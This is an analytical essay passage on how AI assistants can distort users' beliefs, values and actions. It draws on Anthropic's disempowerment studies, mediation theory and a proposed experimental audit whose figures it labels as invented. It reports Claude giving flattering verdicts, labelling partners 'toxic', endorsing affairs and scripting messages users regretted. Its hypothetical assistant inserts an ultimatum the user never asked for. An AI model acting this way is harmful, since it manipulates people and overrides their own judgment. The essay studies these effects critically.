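To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. A small Claude model first filtered out purely technical conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving about 110,000, or 7%. A larger Claude model then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on every axis, following long written instructions. On value judgments, a mild case would be a user who asks once whether it was rude to stop replying to someone after three dates. A severe case would be a user who asks for verdicts on their marriage, children and career and trusts the assistant's judgment more than their own.

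These ratings measure *potential*. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls both the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The visit could reduce the patient's autonomy, but whether it does depends on how the doctor uses that control. The researchers call a distortion *actualized* only when the conversation contains signs that it happened.

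Anthropic published these approximate rates of potential distortion:

| Axis | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on some axis, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 each day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

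These rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues present them as a broad picture. To check the model, a person rated 50 other conversations, which users had sent to Anthropic as feedback. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. False alarms can also greatly inflate the rates for rare categories. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,100 as severe, those errors alone would produce the whole figure for value judgments. On the other hand, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would lower the rates.

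Potential also covers cases that may not be distortions. People in one group with moderate potential asked the AI for complete news articles to publish online. They contributed almost nothing to the writing, but they presumably got what they wanted.

### Verdicts and scripts

Software grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries that give some idea of what happened in each group. In the value-judgment groups, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and Claude answered with verdicts that users seldom objected to. It called partners, parents and colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or cut off contact. In one group, it described users' affairs as a way of choosing authenticity.

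In the action groups, the most common pattern was that Claude wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked Claude what to say in nearly every message to a romantic interest, and it supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users sent the text with few changes and came back for the next message.

The rating instructions distinguish between applying a value the user has expressed and assuming one. An assistant that says "take the job because you said you value stability" does the first. One that says "take the job because it pays more" assumes that money should come first, which the user may never have said. Tom asked only for a comparison of two cities, but he could receive such an assumption along with the facts.

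Anthropic stresses that users asked for these answers and were not passive victims. It describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their judgment. That description fits the many users who wanted a verdict. But someone may ask only what to write, and the script they get will usually settle what to value as well.

In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it verbatim. Compared with this, the scripted romances look exceptional. The finding is less reassuring about influence on values, because the writers in the co-writing interviews also adapted the assistant's sentences but kept the ideas in them. The Stanford study also relied on automated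 ratings. Anthropic warns that such ratings depend heavily on how a researcher words the question, and that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

### What a single transcript can show

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and of actions in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. They found no actualized distortion of value judgments.

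The clearest cases of distorted action involved messages that Claude had drafted or coached. In a group of about 50 conversations, users sent these messages to romantic interests, former partners and relatives, and many regretted it immediately. The summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages damaged the relationship or led the other person to block the user.

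The absence of distorted value judgments is harder to interpret because the instructions define them very narrowly. A user has to adopt a value from the assistant, then reject it and blame the assistant's influence, all in the same conversation. Someone who adopts a value and is content with it counts as a case of moral learning or as "unknown", so the method can find only changes that people come to dislike. The instructions don't require regret for beliefs, and most users who adopted conspiracy theories and similar ideas expressed none.

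A transcript also does not show what the user valued a month earlier, whether a friend had given the same advice, or what happened after the last message. A user who regrets sending a text may never tell the assistant. The transcript also omits the partner's side of a quarrel, so a reader cannot tell whether an assistant's advice to leave the partner was good. Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualized distortion are probably too low, although false alarms could make them too high.

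They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of all ratings were positive. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average on all three axes. They rated conversations with regretted actions lower, as expected, since regret is part of the definition. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so approval does not show that a conversation left someone better informed.

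People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a less directive reply. Still, the result matters because developers use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations in which users invited the assistant to take over. Choosing the replies with the highest scores did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so that reward model would not have corrected the problem or made it much worse.

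The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models cannot fully explain it. Users also rated more conversations about personal topics, but this doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the share rose within those topics as well.

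Signs that users were vulnerable increased especially fast. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings. Better models may also have made fewer plain mistakes for users to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. In that case, the trend could appear even if people used Claude as before. The data cannot separate these explanations.

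### The values an assistant expresses

An earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), examined the assistant's values rather than the user's. It started with 700,000 conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. A model then listed the considerations that seemed to guide each reply. This produced a list of 3,307 values, from "helpfulness", which appeared in 23% of the conversations, to rare ones such as "filial piety".

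The frequency of many values depended on the topic. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were much more common in relationship advice than elsewhere. In about 43% of the conversations, Claude supported values that users had expressed. It reframed them in 7% and resisted them in 5%. Claude expressed the same value as the user in about a fifth of the supportive conversations in which the user stated one.

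Those matches could arise because a user mentioned a value such as authenticity and Claude took it up, or because Claude mentioned it first and the user agreed. Huang and colleagues did not record who mentioned the value first, and they assume that Claude mostly follows the user. How often a model expresses a value such as "healthy boundaries" also doesn't show whether it changes anyone's mind. To find an effect on users, researchers would need to know what people valued before the conversation and some time after it.

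The catalogue does help show when users are likely to notice a value. Claude stated its values most openly when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted, which lets the user see what the disagreement is about. During routine support, its values mostly remained implicit, so a user who gets a helpful draft may not realize that it takes a position.

### Distorted compared with what?

Sharma and colleagues consider a value judgment distorted when it departs from the person's own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. An assistant that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower the user even if its values are good.

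Mediation theory seems to leave no independent standard from which a judgment could depart. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) explains that Verbeek gives up the idea that people can know an "original world" apart from their relations to it. He also replaces the autonomous person as the starting point of morality with intentions that technologies have already helped to form. If technologies help to form every intention, Farah's judgment cannot be faulty merely because an assistant helped to form it.

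An example in the same paper shows why "one's own values" can be an uncomfortable standard for judging harm. In some northern European countries, vacuum cleaners had such short tubes that men got back pain from using them. This discouraged men from cleaning and reinforced the assumption that housework was for women. A couple might sincerely have considered that view their own. An assistant that talked them out of it would have moved them away from their earlier values, but few people would call that a harm.

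The two positions are closer than they first appear. Sharma and colleagues write that each person has to discover their values rather than starting with a finished list, and they accept a change as genuine learning if the user has thought about it and made it their own. Mediation theory, on its weaker reading, holds that people bring habits and convictions to a device, which allows a comparison of these before and after its use.

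They differ most over people who have no settled view. The parents in Verbeek's ultrasound study had probably never asked themselves how much risk of miscarriage they would accept in return for certainty. Farah may never have considered whether her career or her partner's plans should come first. An assistant cannot distort a view she does not have, but how it frames the question could decide which view she forms. Asking whether she is being true to her values does not help here. Mediation theory describes this influence well, but does not settle whether it is wrong.

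### Ethics from within

In a 2019 study of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera, Kudina and Verbeek proposed "ethics from within", a way to judge technologies without fixed values. They were responding to the moral Collingridge dilemma, the worry that a technology may change the values people would use to judge it.

Kudina and Verbeek propose studying a value while it is changing. They examined online discussions of Google Glass to see how people expressed what privacy meant to them in light of the device. If privacy means that nobody opens your letters or looks through your window, that doesn't settle whether a stranger in a café may wear a camera that could be recording. They think that by following how people work out such questions, ethicists can anticipate a little of where a value is going while designers can still respond, without having to judge technology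 from a position outside it.

A technology can strengthen the value it threatens. Philosophical Disquisitions, the blog of the philosopher John Danaher, offers some support for this. Online tracking has threatened privacy, and people have responded by worrying more about privacy and demanding new rules.

Danaher also draws a less hopeful comparison with the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience. Paul argues that people cannot rationally judge in advance whether having a child will be good for them, partly because the child will change what they care about. If an assistant had a comparable effect, its users' later satisfaction would be weak evidence that the assistant had been good for them, because it would have helped to form the standards they were judging by.

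Ethics from within was easier to apply to Google Glass than it is to an AI assistant. Everyone in the café could see the device, and people who had never worn it could argue about it in public. A conversation with an assistant usually has no witnesses. If it slowly changes what Farah expects from a supportive partner, nobody is there to point out that she used to expect something else. Ethics from within seems to need people who can point out such changes, and an assistant's users may have to find them.

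### How technologies change morality

In 2023, Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra set out to organize the ways technologies change moral beliefs and practices. According to *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to their paper, they identified decisional, relational and perceptual mechanisms.

A technology changes decisions by altering what people can choose and how much effort each choice takes. Danaher's blog gives the example of the alcohol interlock, which prevents a drunk driver from starting a car. The interlock removes the option of driving drunk, which existed only because of cars, and creates a new decision about whether to install the device. An assistant that drafts a breakup message in seconds makes it much easier to take an option people already had.

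Relational changes affect what people expect of each other. For example, an always-attentive assistant might make a tired partner look neglectful. Perceptual changes affect how a situation appears, as when an ultrasound image makes a fetus look like a patient.

The reply adds that these effects also depend on moral concepts, such as "brain death". With ventilators, doctors could keep a body breathing after the brain had permanently stopped working. What they owed such a patient then depended on whether the patient was dead, and the concept of brain death supplied an answer. The reply calls this *second-order mediation*, because the concept channels the moral effects of the changes the technology made. It treats "reproductive autonomy" in the same way.

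This addition may be even more important for assistants than for ventilators. When ventilators were introduced, doctors, lawyers and the public had to argue about what to call the patients' condition, whereas an assistant can provide the concept in the same sentence as its advice. Suppose a man forgets a promise to his wife. She may remind him if she thinks of this as carelessness, but she may feel entitled to leave if an assistant calls it "gaslighting", which means deliberately making someone doubt their own memory.

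Her values may not have changed. She may always have believed that nobody should stay with a manipulator, and the new word may only have led her to apply that belief to her husband. Under Sharma and colleagues' instructions, "he is a narcissist" would count as a claim of fact and "he is selfish" as a value judgment. Words like "toxic" both describe and judge, so a study that counts beliefs and values separately could easily misclassify this kind of influence.

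### Four standards for one message

Suppose Farah's new employer wants an answer, and her partner still cannot move before the summer. She asks the assistant what to write to her partner, and it drafts, "I've put your plans first for years. I'm taking this job, and I need to know by Friday whether you're coming." Farah had not mentioned a deadline or years of putting her partner first. She thinks the message sounds strong and sends it unchanged.

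**Later regret** is the sign Sharma and colleagues rely on for actions and value judgments. If Farah's partner moves out and she tells the assistant that the message wasn't really her, they would count it as an actualized distortion. If her partner instead offers to move in the spring, she would probably never think about the message again, even though the assistant's part in it would be the same. The instructions try to exclude regret that is only about a bad outcome, but people seldom examine a message that worked.

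In a third possible case, her partner leaves and Farah concludes that she was right to put herself first. If she got this conviction from the draft, the influence went deeper than in the other two cases, but she has no regret that would reveal it. Regret is therefore a good reason to look at a conversation more closely, but a lack of regret is very weak evidence that there was no such influence.

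**Endorsement after disclosure** would test whether Farah still prefers the ultimatum after someone shows her which parts of the message did not come from her, along with another draft that only asks to talk on Saturday. If she does, she can more justifiably call the ultimatum her own. The test could be done before her partner answers, so it would not depend on how things turn out. It also does not require her to have held a view beforehand, so a mediation theorist could accept it too.

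But disclosure may come too late. People who wrote with a biased assistant kept their new attitudes after the researchers told them about the bias. Farah might likewise endorse the deadline because the draft has already persuaded her that she deserves one. The second draft should help more than a warning because she can compare it with the first. Her answer would also be more reliable if she gave it again some weeks later, after talking to a friend.

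**The ability to contest** concerns the conversation itself. The assistant could have written, "I've assumed that your career should come first here. Is that right?" and Farah could have said no. Instead, it left the assumption implicit in a sentence about Friday. A rater can see this in the transcript without knowing what Farah values, and whether she had a settled view does not matter.

A reply can easily appear to meet this standard without doing so. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a parent asks whether to allow a screaming toddler ten more minutes of television. Both sample replies recommend keeping to the limit, but the one they label as avoiding disempowerment adds that the parent knows the child best. Adding a similar phrase under Farah's draft would not have changed the deadline. The user must be able to see the assumption and have a realistic chance to reject it. Even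 this can be too much to ask in an emergency, and Sharma and colleagues agree that safety should come first when someone is in acute crisis.

**The breadth of remaining options** concerns what Farah can do next. After an ultimatum, she has to carry out the threat or withdraw it unless her partner gives in. A request to talk would have left her more options. But the number of options cannot be the measure of harm, because accepting the job also closes some off, and a driver may be glad of an alcohol interlock. Losing whatever would allow her to change her mind is more serious. If the message drives away her partner and their friends, she loses the people most likely to tell her that the assistant's picture of the relationship was one-sided. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering models made people less willing to repair a conflict, and that unwillingness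 could lead to this kind of loss.

Whether Farah could contest the assistant's assumption seems the best test to start with, because it applies before anyone knows the outcome and does not require her to have had fixed values. The options she has left then show how much is at stake. An assumption she had no real chance to notice matters little in a thank-you note and a great deal in an ultimatum. By this reasoning, the assistant did something wrong even if her partner happily moves in the spring, much as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend does wrong even if the road is clear. Her regret or endorsement is useful evidence on the separate question of whether the assistant also harmed her.

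All four standards are about Farah, although her partner received the message. She could learn exactly how the assistant had influenced her, reject none of it, and still be treating her partner unfairly. We can use the standards to judge whether she acquired a value in an acceptable way, but we need ordinary moral argument to judge whether the value is good. Mediation theory doesn't rule out such argument, since people whose values were partly formed by technologies can still give each other reasons why a message was unkind.

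## Could mediation analysis be used to audit a model's effects on values?

We can judge Farah's message from one conversation, but an audit covers a product that millions of people use in different ways, so auditors need to know which effects to look for. Mediation theory can help through what Verbeek calls "mediation analysis", which is different from the statistical method of the same name.

### Two methods with the same name

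In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek defines a mediation analysis as an informed prediction of how a product will shape what its users perceive and do. Designers would make it while they can still change the product. They could easily miss some effects, because these also depend on the users and on the technology itself. Revolving doors, for example, keep drafts out of a building as intended, but also keep out people in wheelchairs.

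One of Verbeek's examples is the Dutch design collective Eternally Yours, which wanted people to keep their furniture longer. Sigrid Smits designed a couch with a pattern stitched into the velour that appears only as the fabric wears. Verbeek plausibly expects owners to grow attached to it, but he does not compare them with owners of ordinary couches. A mediation analysis of this kind produces a hypothesis that an audit would have to test.

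Statistical mediation analysis starts from data. Researchers use it to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Suppose autocomplete changes opinions more than reading the same arguments does, partly because the arguments come to feel like the writer's own. In the simplest version of the method,

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here *a* is how much autocomplete strengthens this feeling, and *b* is how much more opinions shift for each extra point of the feeling among people who encountered the arguments in the same way. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the feeling accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 points of the shift. The estimate that a sense of ownership explained about a third of the effect of AI-written goals follows the same logic.

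The estimate of *b* is the weak part of the analysis because researchers can randomly assign which tool people use, but not how much ownership they feel. People already inclined to agree with the assistant might both feel more ownership and change their opinions more easily, which would make the estimate too large.

Verbeek's kind of analysis can help researchers choose which mediators to measure, such as a feeling of authorship in an embodiment relation or loyalty to a partner in an alterity relation. Statistical mediation analysis can then estimate how much each one matters.

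### Tools for designers, users and regulators

FutureLearn's *Anticipating the Moral Dimensions of Technology-in-design* turns Verbeek's idea into three questions for designers.

Designers first ask where a technology acts on people. A speed bump acts on them physically, a beeping navigation system acts cognitively, and a good bus service changes the context in which they decide whether to drive. Designers also ask how strong and how visible the influence is. Strong influences are coercive if visible and "decisive" if hidden, as when a building has no elevator and everyone takes the stairs. Weak influences are persuasive if visible and seductive if hidden. Designers finally ask what the technology changes, which may be an individual's experience or actions, or a society's practices or ways of interpreting things.

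These answers combine into 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 possibilities, which can help us imagine what effects a model might have. Walter's email summary, for instance, affects him cognitively without his noticing. But to say whether it is seductive or decisive, we need to know how strongly it affects him, and an audit is supposed to find that out.

The *guidance ethics approach* involves the people who use a technology or live with its effects. Verbeek developed it with Daniël Tijink and ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society. The four cases in Verbeek and Tijink's *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (2019) include AI in psychiatric care and Facebook's news feed. Participants analyze the technology where people use it, anticipate its effects on everyone involved and identify the values at stake. They then decide what to do about the technology, its surroundings (through new rules, for example) and its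 users (through education, for example).

ECP's *Guidance ethics approach* says the main question is now how to deal with a technology responsibly, rather than whether to accept it. FutureLearn's *The Guidance Ethics Approach* accordingly prefers "accompaniment" to "assessment", a term it uses for medical committees approving or rejecting a proposal.

Auditors could use a guidance ethics workshop to work out what to measure, but it could not replace the audit itself, because an audit is a form of assessment. For example, one of Walter's colleagues might remark that every message has seemed equally urgent since the summaries were introduced, an effect an outsider might never have considered. However, people can only raise effects they have noticed or can imagine.

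Wellner writes for regulators, who face the problem that laws quickly become outdated. The first draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, appeared in April 2021, and ChatGPT came out before negotiations ended in December 2023. Wellner argues that a map of risks based on human-technology relations would be easier to adapt to new products than a list of applications.

Wellner reverses the arrow in all four of Ihde's relations, not just the background relation. A face-recognition gate creates an "algorithmic bodily relation". News feeds and job-screening programs fall under "maximum opacity", written I ← (algorithm – dataset), because people cannot see how the system selects what it shows. Wellner calls the relation to a chatbot "Her".

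For each relation, Wellner asks in what space it takes place, which political actions it makes possible or blocks, and what is at stake. Several recommendations follow. Companies should disclose that a chatbot is a machine, why it starts a conversation, and what the conversation is for. They should explain the logic of an opaque system without having to reveal trade secrets. Political advertisements should be open to everyone, so that opponents can answer them. People who suffer losses because a company delegated a decision to AI without their consent should receive compensation.

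Most of these recommendations concern disclosure, but warnings about bias did not protect people in the autocomplete experiments. Wellner also doesn't propose a way to measure whether a rule works. Still, a duty to disclose a chatbot's purpose would help auditors test whether users move toward that purpose.

### A proposed audit

The procedure below combines these tools with a randomized experiment. It is a proposal, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

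1. Map how people use the product, including features that work without a request.
2. Identify the relation in each important use from the user's attention, sense of authorship, response to failures and checks.
3. State what the assistant amplifies and reduces in that use.
4. Predict an effect on a particular value, in writing, before collecting any data.
5. Measure the effect against a control group.
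6. Judge the result by a standard chosen in advance.

Conversation records are a good source for the map, but they can leave out autocomplete and email summaries, so auditors also need a list of the product's features. They could add staged interviews, like those Yun and colleagues held about Day, to identify relations.

To tell what an assistant reduces, auditors need to look beyond its answers. If they were auditing advice on job offers, they might ask 50 people who have moved for work what turned out to matter, then check which of these considerations the assistant tends to leave out.

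The prediction has to be specific enough to test. For example, "People who write with autocomplete will become more favorable to moving for a job than people who read the same arguments" could turn out to be false. "The assistant may influence how people think about work" is too vague, because almost any result would be compatible with it.

One candidate for the standard is OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values, including human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that when instructions don't cover a situation, models need to understand people's intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose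 and act for themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage saying that a model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email. But the model should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

Auditors could measure this value in three ways. To test understanding, they could ask participants to explain the best arguments on both sides. To test choice, they could show participants what the assistant left out and see whether they keep their opinion. To test action, they could ask participants whether the text they wrote expresses what they meant. People also change their minds when they learn something, so a change of opinion is not in itself a failure.

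Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. Auditors would therefore have to add their own thresholds. Letting a company write the standard by which others judge it also seems unwise.

Dutch philosophers discussed a similar problem in the 1990s, when Hans Achterhuis proposed that people should "moralize" devices, for example by relying on a showerhead to save water. Critics feared that this would reduce human freedom and let engineers settle moral questions. Verbeek replied that devices steer people anyway, so if nobody discusses how they do it, the designers decide alone. He recommended a form of *constructive technology assessment*, in which users, pressure groups and companies consider a design together. A similar group could set an audit's thresholds.

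### An example with invented numbers

Suppose auditors find that an assistant's advice on job offers emphasizes salary and independence and plays down ties to other people. They predict that users will agree more with the statement "People should be willing to move for a better job, even if their partner would rather stay."

The auditors recruit 1,600 people, who rate the statement from 1 to 5. A week later, everyone writes advice to a friend who has an offer in another city. The auditors randomly assign 400 people to each of four groups. One group writes without AI, another first reads a fixed text containing the assistant's arguments, a third writes with autocomplete, and the last discusses the question with the assistant before writing. Everyone then rates the statement again.

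On average, agreement rises by 0.10 points without AI text, 0.25 with the fixed text, 0.45 with autocomplete and 0.40 after the dialogue. The rise in the group without AI text might come from thinking about the question while writing. Without this group, the auditors would attribute that part of the change to the assistant.

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.071. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.071 ≈ 0.14 points on either side of the difference.

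| Comparison | What it estimates | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text − no AI text | effect of the content | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Autocomplete − fixed text | what writing with the assistant adds | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Dialogue − fixed text | what talking with the assistant adds | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Autocomplete − dialogue | which of the two has more effect | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 |

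Autocomplete shifts opinions by 0.35 points compared with no AI text. The content accounts for 0.15 points of this shift, and the way people encounter it accounts for the other 0.20. With the values of *a* and *b* above, people's feeling that the arguments are their own would explain half of that 0.20.

The auditors cannot say whether autocomplete or dialogue has more influence, because the last interval includes zero. If the true difference were 0.05, they would need about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

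Two of the other intervals barely exclude zero. Making four comparisons also increases the risk that at least one interval will exclude zero by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for this, would widen each interval to about ±0.18, and only the interval for the difference between autocomplete and the fixed text would still exclude zero.

Separating content from relation also depends on the groups receiving the same arguments. Autocomplete continues each person's sentences, and a dialogue responds to their objections, so the content will probably differ. The auditors could therefore give each reader the exact text that one participant in the autocomplete or dialogue group received, which would require a separate group of readers for each.

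Suppose a panel has decided that the way people encounter the arguments may add at most 0.10 points. The results for autocomplete and dialogue would both be inconclusive. The interval for autocomplete runs from 0.06 to 0.34, so its effect could be below or above the limit. If the estimate stayed at 0.20, about 770 people per group would be enough to show that autocomplete exceeds the limit.

The measurements of understanding could change the verdict. If people who had a dialogue explained the partner's side better than readers did, some of their additional shift might come from learning, which the Model Spec encourages. The same shift would be harder to defend if they had gained no understanding.

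Such an audit may itself change what participants value, and telling them afterward may not undo the change. Auditors should therefore test the assistant as the company sells it, without adding a slant. They should also exclude people who are facing the decision in question and, at the end, give everyone the arguments the assistant left out.

### When analysts disagree or users switch

Different analysts may assign the same use to different relations. For example, Wellner places Gmail's Smart Compose under "Her", but an analyst who focuses on the email's signer might call it embodiment.

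Auditors can find out how serious the problem is by having two analysts classify the same sessions separately. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the analysts agree on 80% of sessions and would agree on 50% by chance, κ = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If κ is low, they should improve their definitions before the trial begins.

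Their disagreement would not affect the main result, because the auditors assign people to autocomplete and not to "embodiment". Autocomplete adds 0.20 points however the relation is classified. A company could therefore run the same experiment without Ihde's categories, which weakens the case for using the theory in an audit.

Researchers could test whether the human-technology relation matters apart from the interface by giving two groups the same chat window but introducing it to one group as a reference work and to the other as a conversation partner. They would first check that the two groups had related to it differently. If its effects on their values then differed as the theory predicts, the classification would have proved useful.

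Users also switch between relations, as Yun and colleagues found with Day, so auditors need to classify each exchange rather than each person. They should still compare the groups as originally assigned. If a third of the exchanges in the dialogue group were requests for facts, this comparison would measure the effect of offering people a dialogue, not the effect of alterity alone. The effect of the offer is often more useful to know, because a company decides what to offer.

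### Changes too slow for a trial

A trial that ends after one session cannot show whether a change in people's values lasts. In the political persuasion experiments, part of the opinion change remained a month later, but the shift in how people described their values after discussing a dilemma faded within minutes. We therefore can't assume that small effects add up or that they disappear.

A company could withhold a new feature from a random group of users for six months. But some of them would leave, and others would use a competitor's product. The rest would still receive messages that other people had written with AI. This would make the comparison less informative and probably make the feature's effect look smaller than it is.

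Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss some changes. If assistants gradually changed what everyone expects of a supportive partner, people with and without the feature would change alike, and the trial would show no difference between them. Surveys that repeat the same questions for years could detect the change, but could not easily show that AI caused it.

Yun and colleagues recommend tracking how people and AI systems change together over time. Auditors would have to do this anyway, because a new version of a model can keep the same name but influence people differently.

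### Power and collectives

Even a years-long audit would mostly measure individuals. Several philosophers think postphenomenology has the same limitation. As Longo and Kudina report, David Kaplan warned in 2009 that postphenomenology risks being "naïve to power" unless it engages with political economy and historical critique. Andrew Feenberg has called for studying "humans–technology" relations, in the plural, to understand how technological design forms social and political groups.

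The shift of 0.20 points in the invented example is hardly noticeable in one person, but it can matter across a population. Suppose a population is evenly divided on a question, with opinions distributed in a bell curve. If everyone shifted by 0.20 standard deviations in the same direction, the split would become about 58% to 42%. Friends and newspapers also influence people, but usually in different directions, whereas a single company's assistant could push millions of people the same way.

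Longo and Kudina reply that more recent work in postphenomenology rejects the picture of the solitary user that the critics attribute to it. Even someone who asks ChatGPT for a portrait and shows it to nobody reads it with expectations learned from others, and the model learned from many people's writing. Longo and Kudina conclude that power is already present in the relation, because it affects how people appear to one another.

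This answers the charge of individualism well, but it answers Kaplan less convincingly. We can describe how a portrait becomes public without learning who profits from the model, who can change it overnight and who has no say. Wellner takes the criticism further by extending the analysis from users to developers, platform owners and regulators.

Auditors could cover some of this by recording who can change the assistant's hidden instructions and what that party stands to gain. They could also randomly assign whole workplaces instead of individuals, then check whether colleagues' opinions become more alike and whether anyone still speaks for the minority view in meetings.

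Assigning whole workplaces makes the results less precise, because colleagues resemble each other. The study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people, where m is the number of people per workplace and ρ is the correlation between colleagues. With 20 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so 400 participants provide about as much information as 205 unrelated people.

### Is the answer inside the model?

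Longo and Kudina argue that the common description of AI systems as "black boxes" misleads people who want to understand a system's politics. The metaphor means that outsiders can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between, so auditors might hope to avoid the difficulties above by examining the model itself.

They find two assumptions in it. One is that whatever matters politically is hidden in the system's code or training data, so the remedy is to open the system up. The other is that the algorithm is separate from people and acts on them from outside. If both were true, users who cannot see inside the system would have no way to understand or contest what it does to them.

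Longo and Kudina challenge the first assumption with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of a category mistake. Ryle imagined a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. In their view, someone who looks for political meaning in the code makes a similar mistake, because how a system works and what is at stake in its use are different kinds of questions. Published code may mean nothing to the public. Conversely, Uber drivers who have never seen the app's algorithm have learned to influence its surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high.

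They reject the second assumption, drawing on Hannah Arendt's view that political meaning arises when people see and judge events from different positions in a shared world. Users do this when they correct an AI portrait or discuss it online, so a system's meaning develops as people use it.

The invented example supports part of this argument, because the same model shifted opinions by different amounts as a fixed text and as autocomplete, and inspecting the model alone would not have revealed the difference. But users' own interpretations are not enough either. Drivers can work out surge pricing because it affects their income, whereas most people who wrote with a biased assistant did not notice the bias. Someone with access to the hidden instructions could have identified it quickly.

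An audit therefore needs an experiment to find the effect and access to the system to find what causes it. Longo and Kudina would probably accept this, since they recommend studying how people use AI "alongside audits of models and data". They also advise designers to build in "productive friction", meaning features that encourage users to revise or contest an output. Auditors could test such a feature by adding a fifth group to the experiment.

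### Who could run an audit, and what EU law permits

The developer is in the best position to run an audit. It can see how people use the product, give different versions to different users and fix any problems it finds. It also has an interest in a favorable result, so it should at least publish its predictions and thresholds before it begins.

University researchers can recruit participants and connect a model to their own text editor or chat window without the developer's help, as in the autocomplete experiments. But their version may lack the real product's hidden instructions and memory, and they cannot see how its customers normally use it. To fill these gaps, they would need the developer to share the instructions and privacy-protecting summaries of conversations, announce updates and keep older versions available. Civil society groups could help choose the values to study and recruit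 people who rarely take part in experiments.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also demand access to the most advanced models, although its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

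Some of the EU AI Act's rules concern influence on users. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Act also prohibits AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

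With access to a model, the Commission could arrange an experiment like the one above, using paid participants. It is less clear whether it could make a company hand over conversation records or withhold a feature from some users for six months. An effect on values would also not be illegal in itself. The ban on manipulation applies to techniques that seriously distort people's behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A writing tool that makes people slightly more willing to move for a job would be unlikely to fall under this ban.

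In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act's focus on risk needs a complement for such cases. They want regulators and ethicists to attend to social disruptions that the law cannot easily capture, and to adapt as people's practices change. Audit evidence would help them do this even when no company has broken a rule.

For now, the Commission has more urgent concerns. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A university or a developer is therefore more likely than the Commission to carry out the first audit of a model's effects on values.
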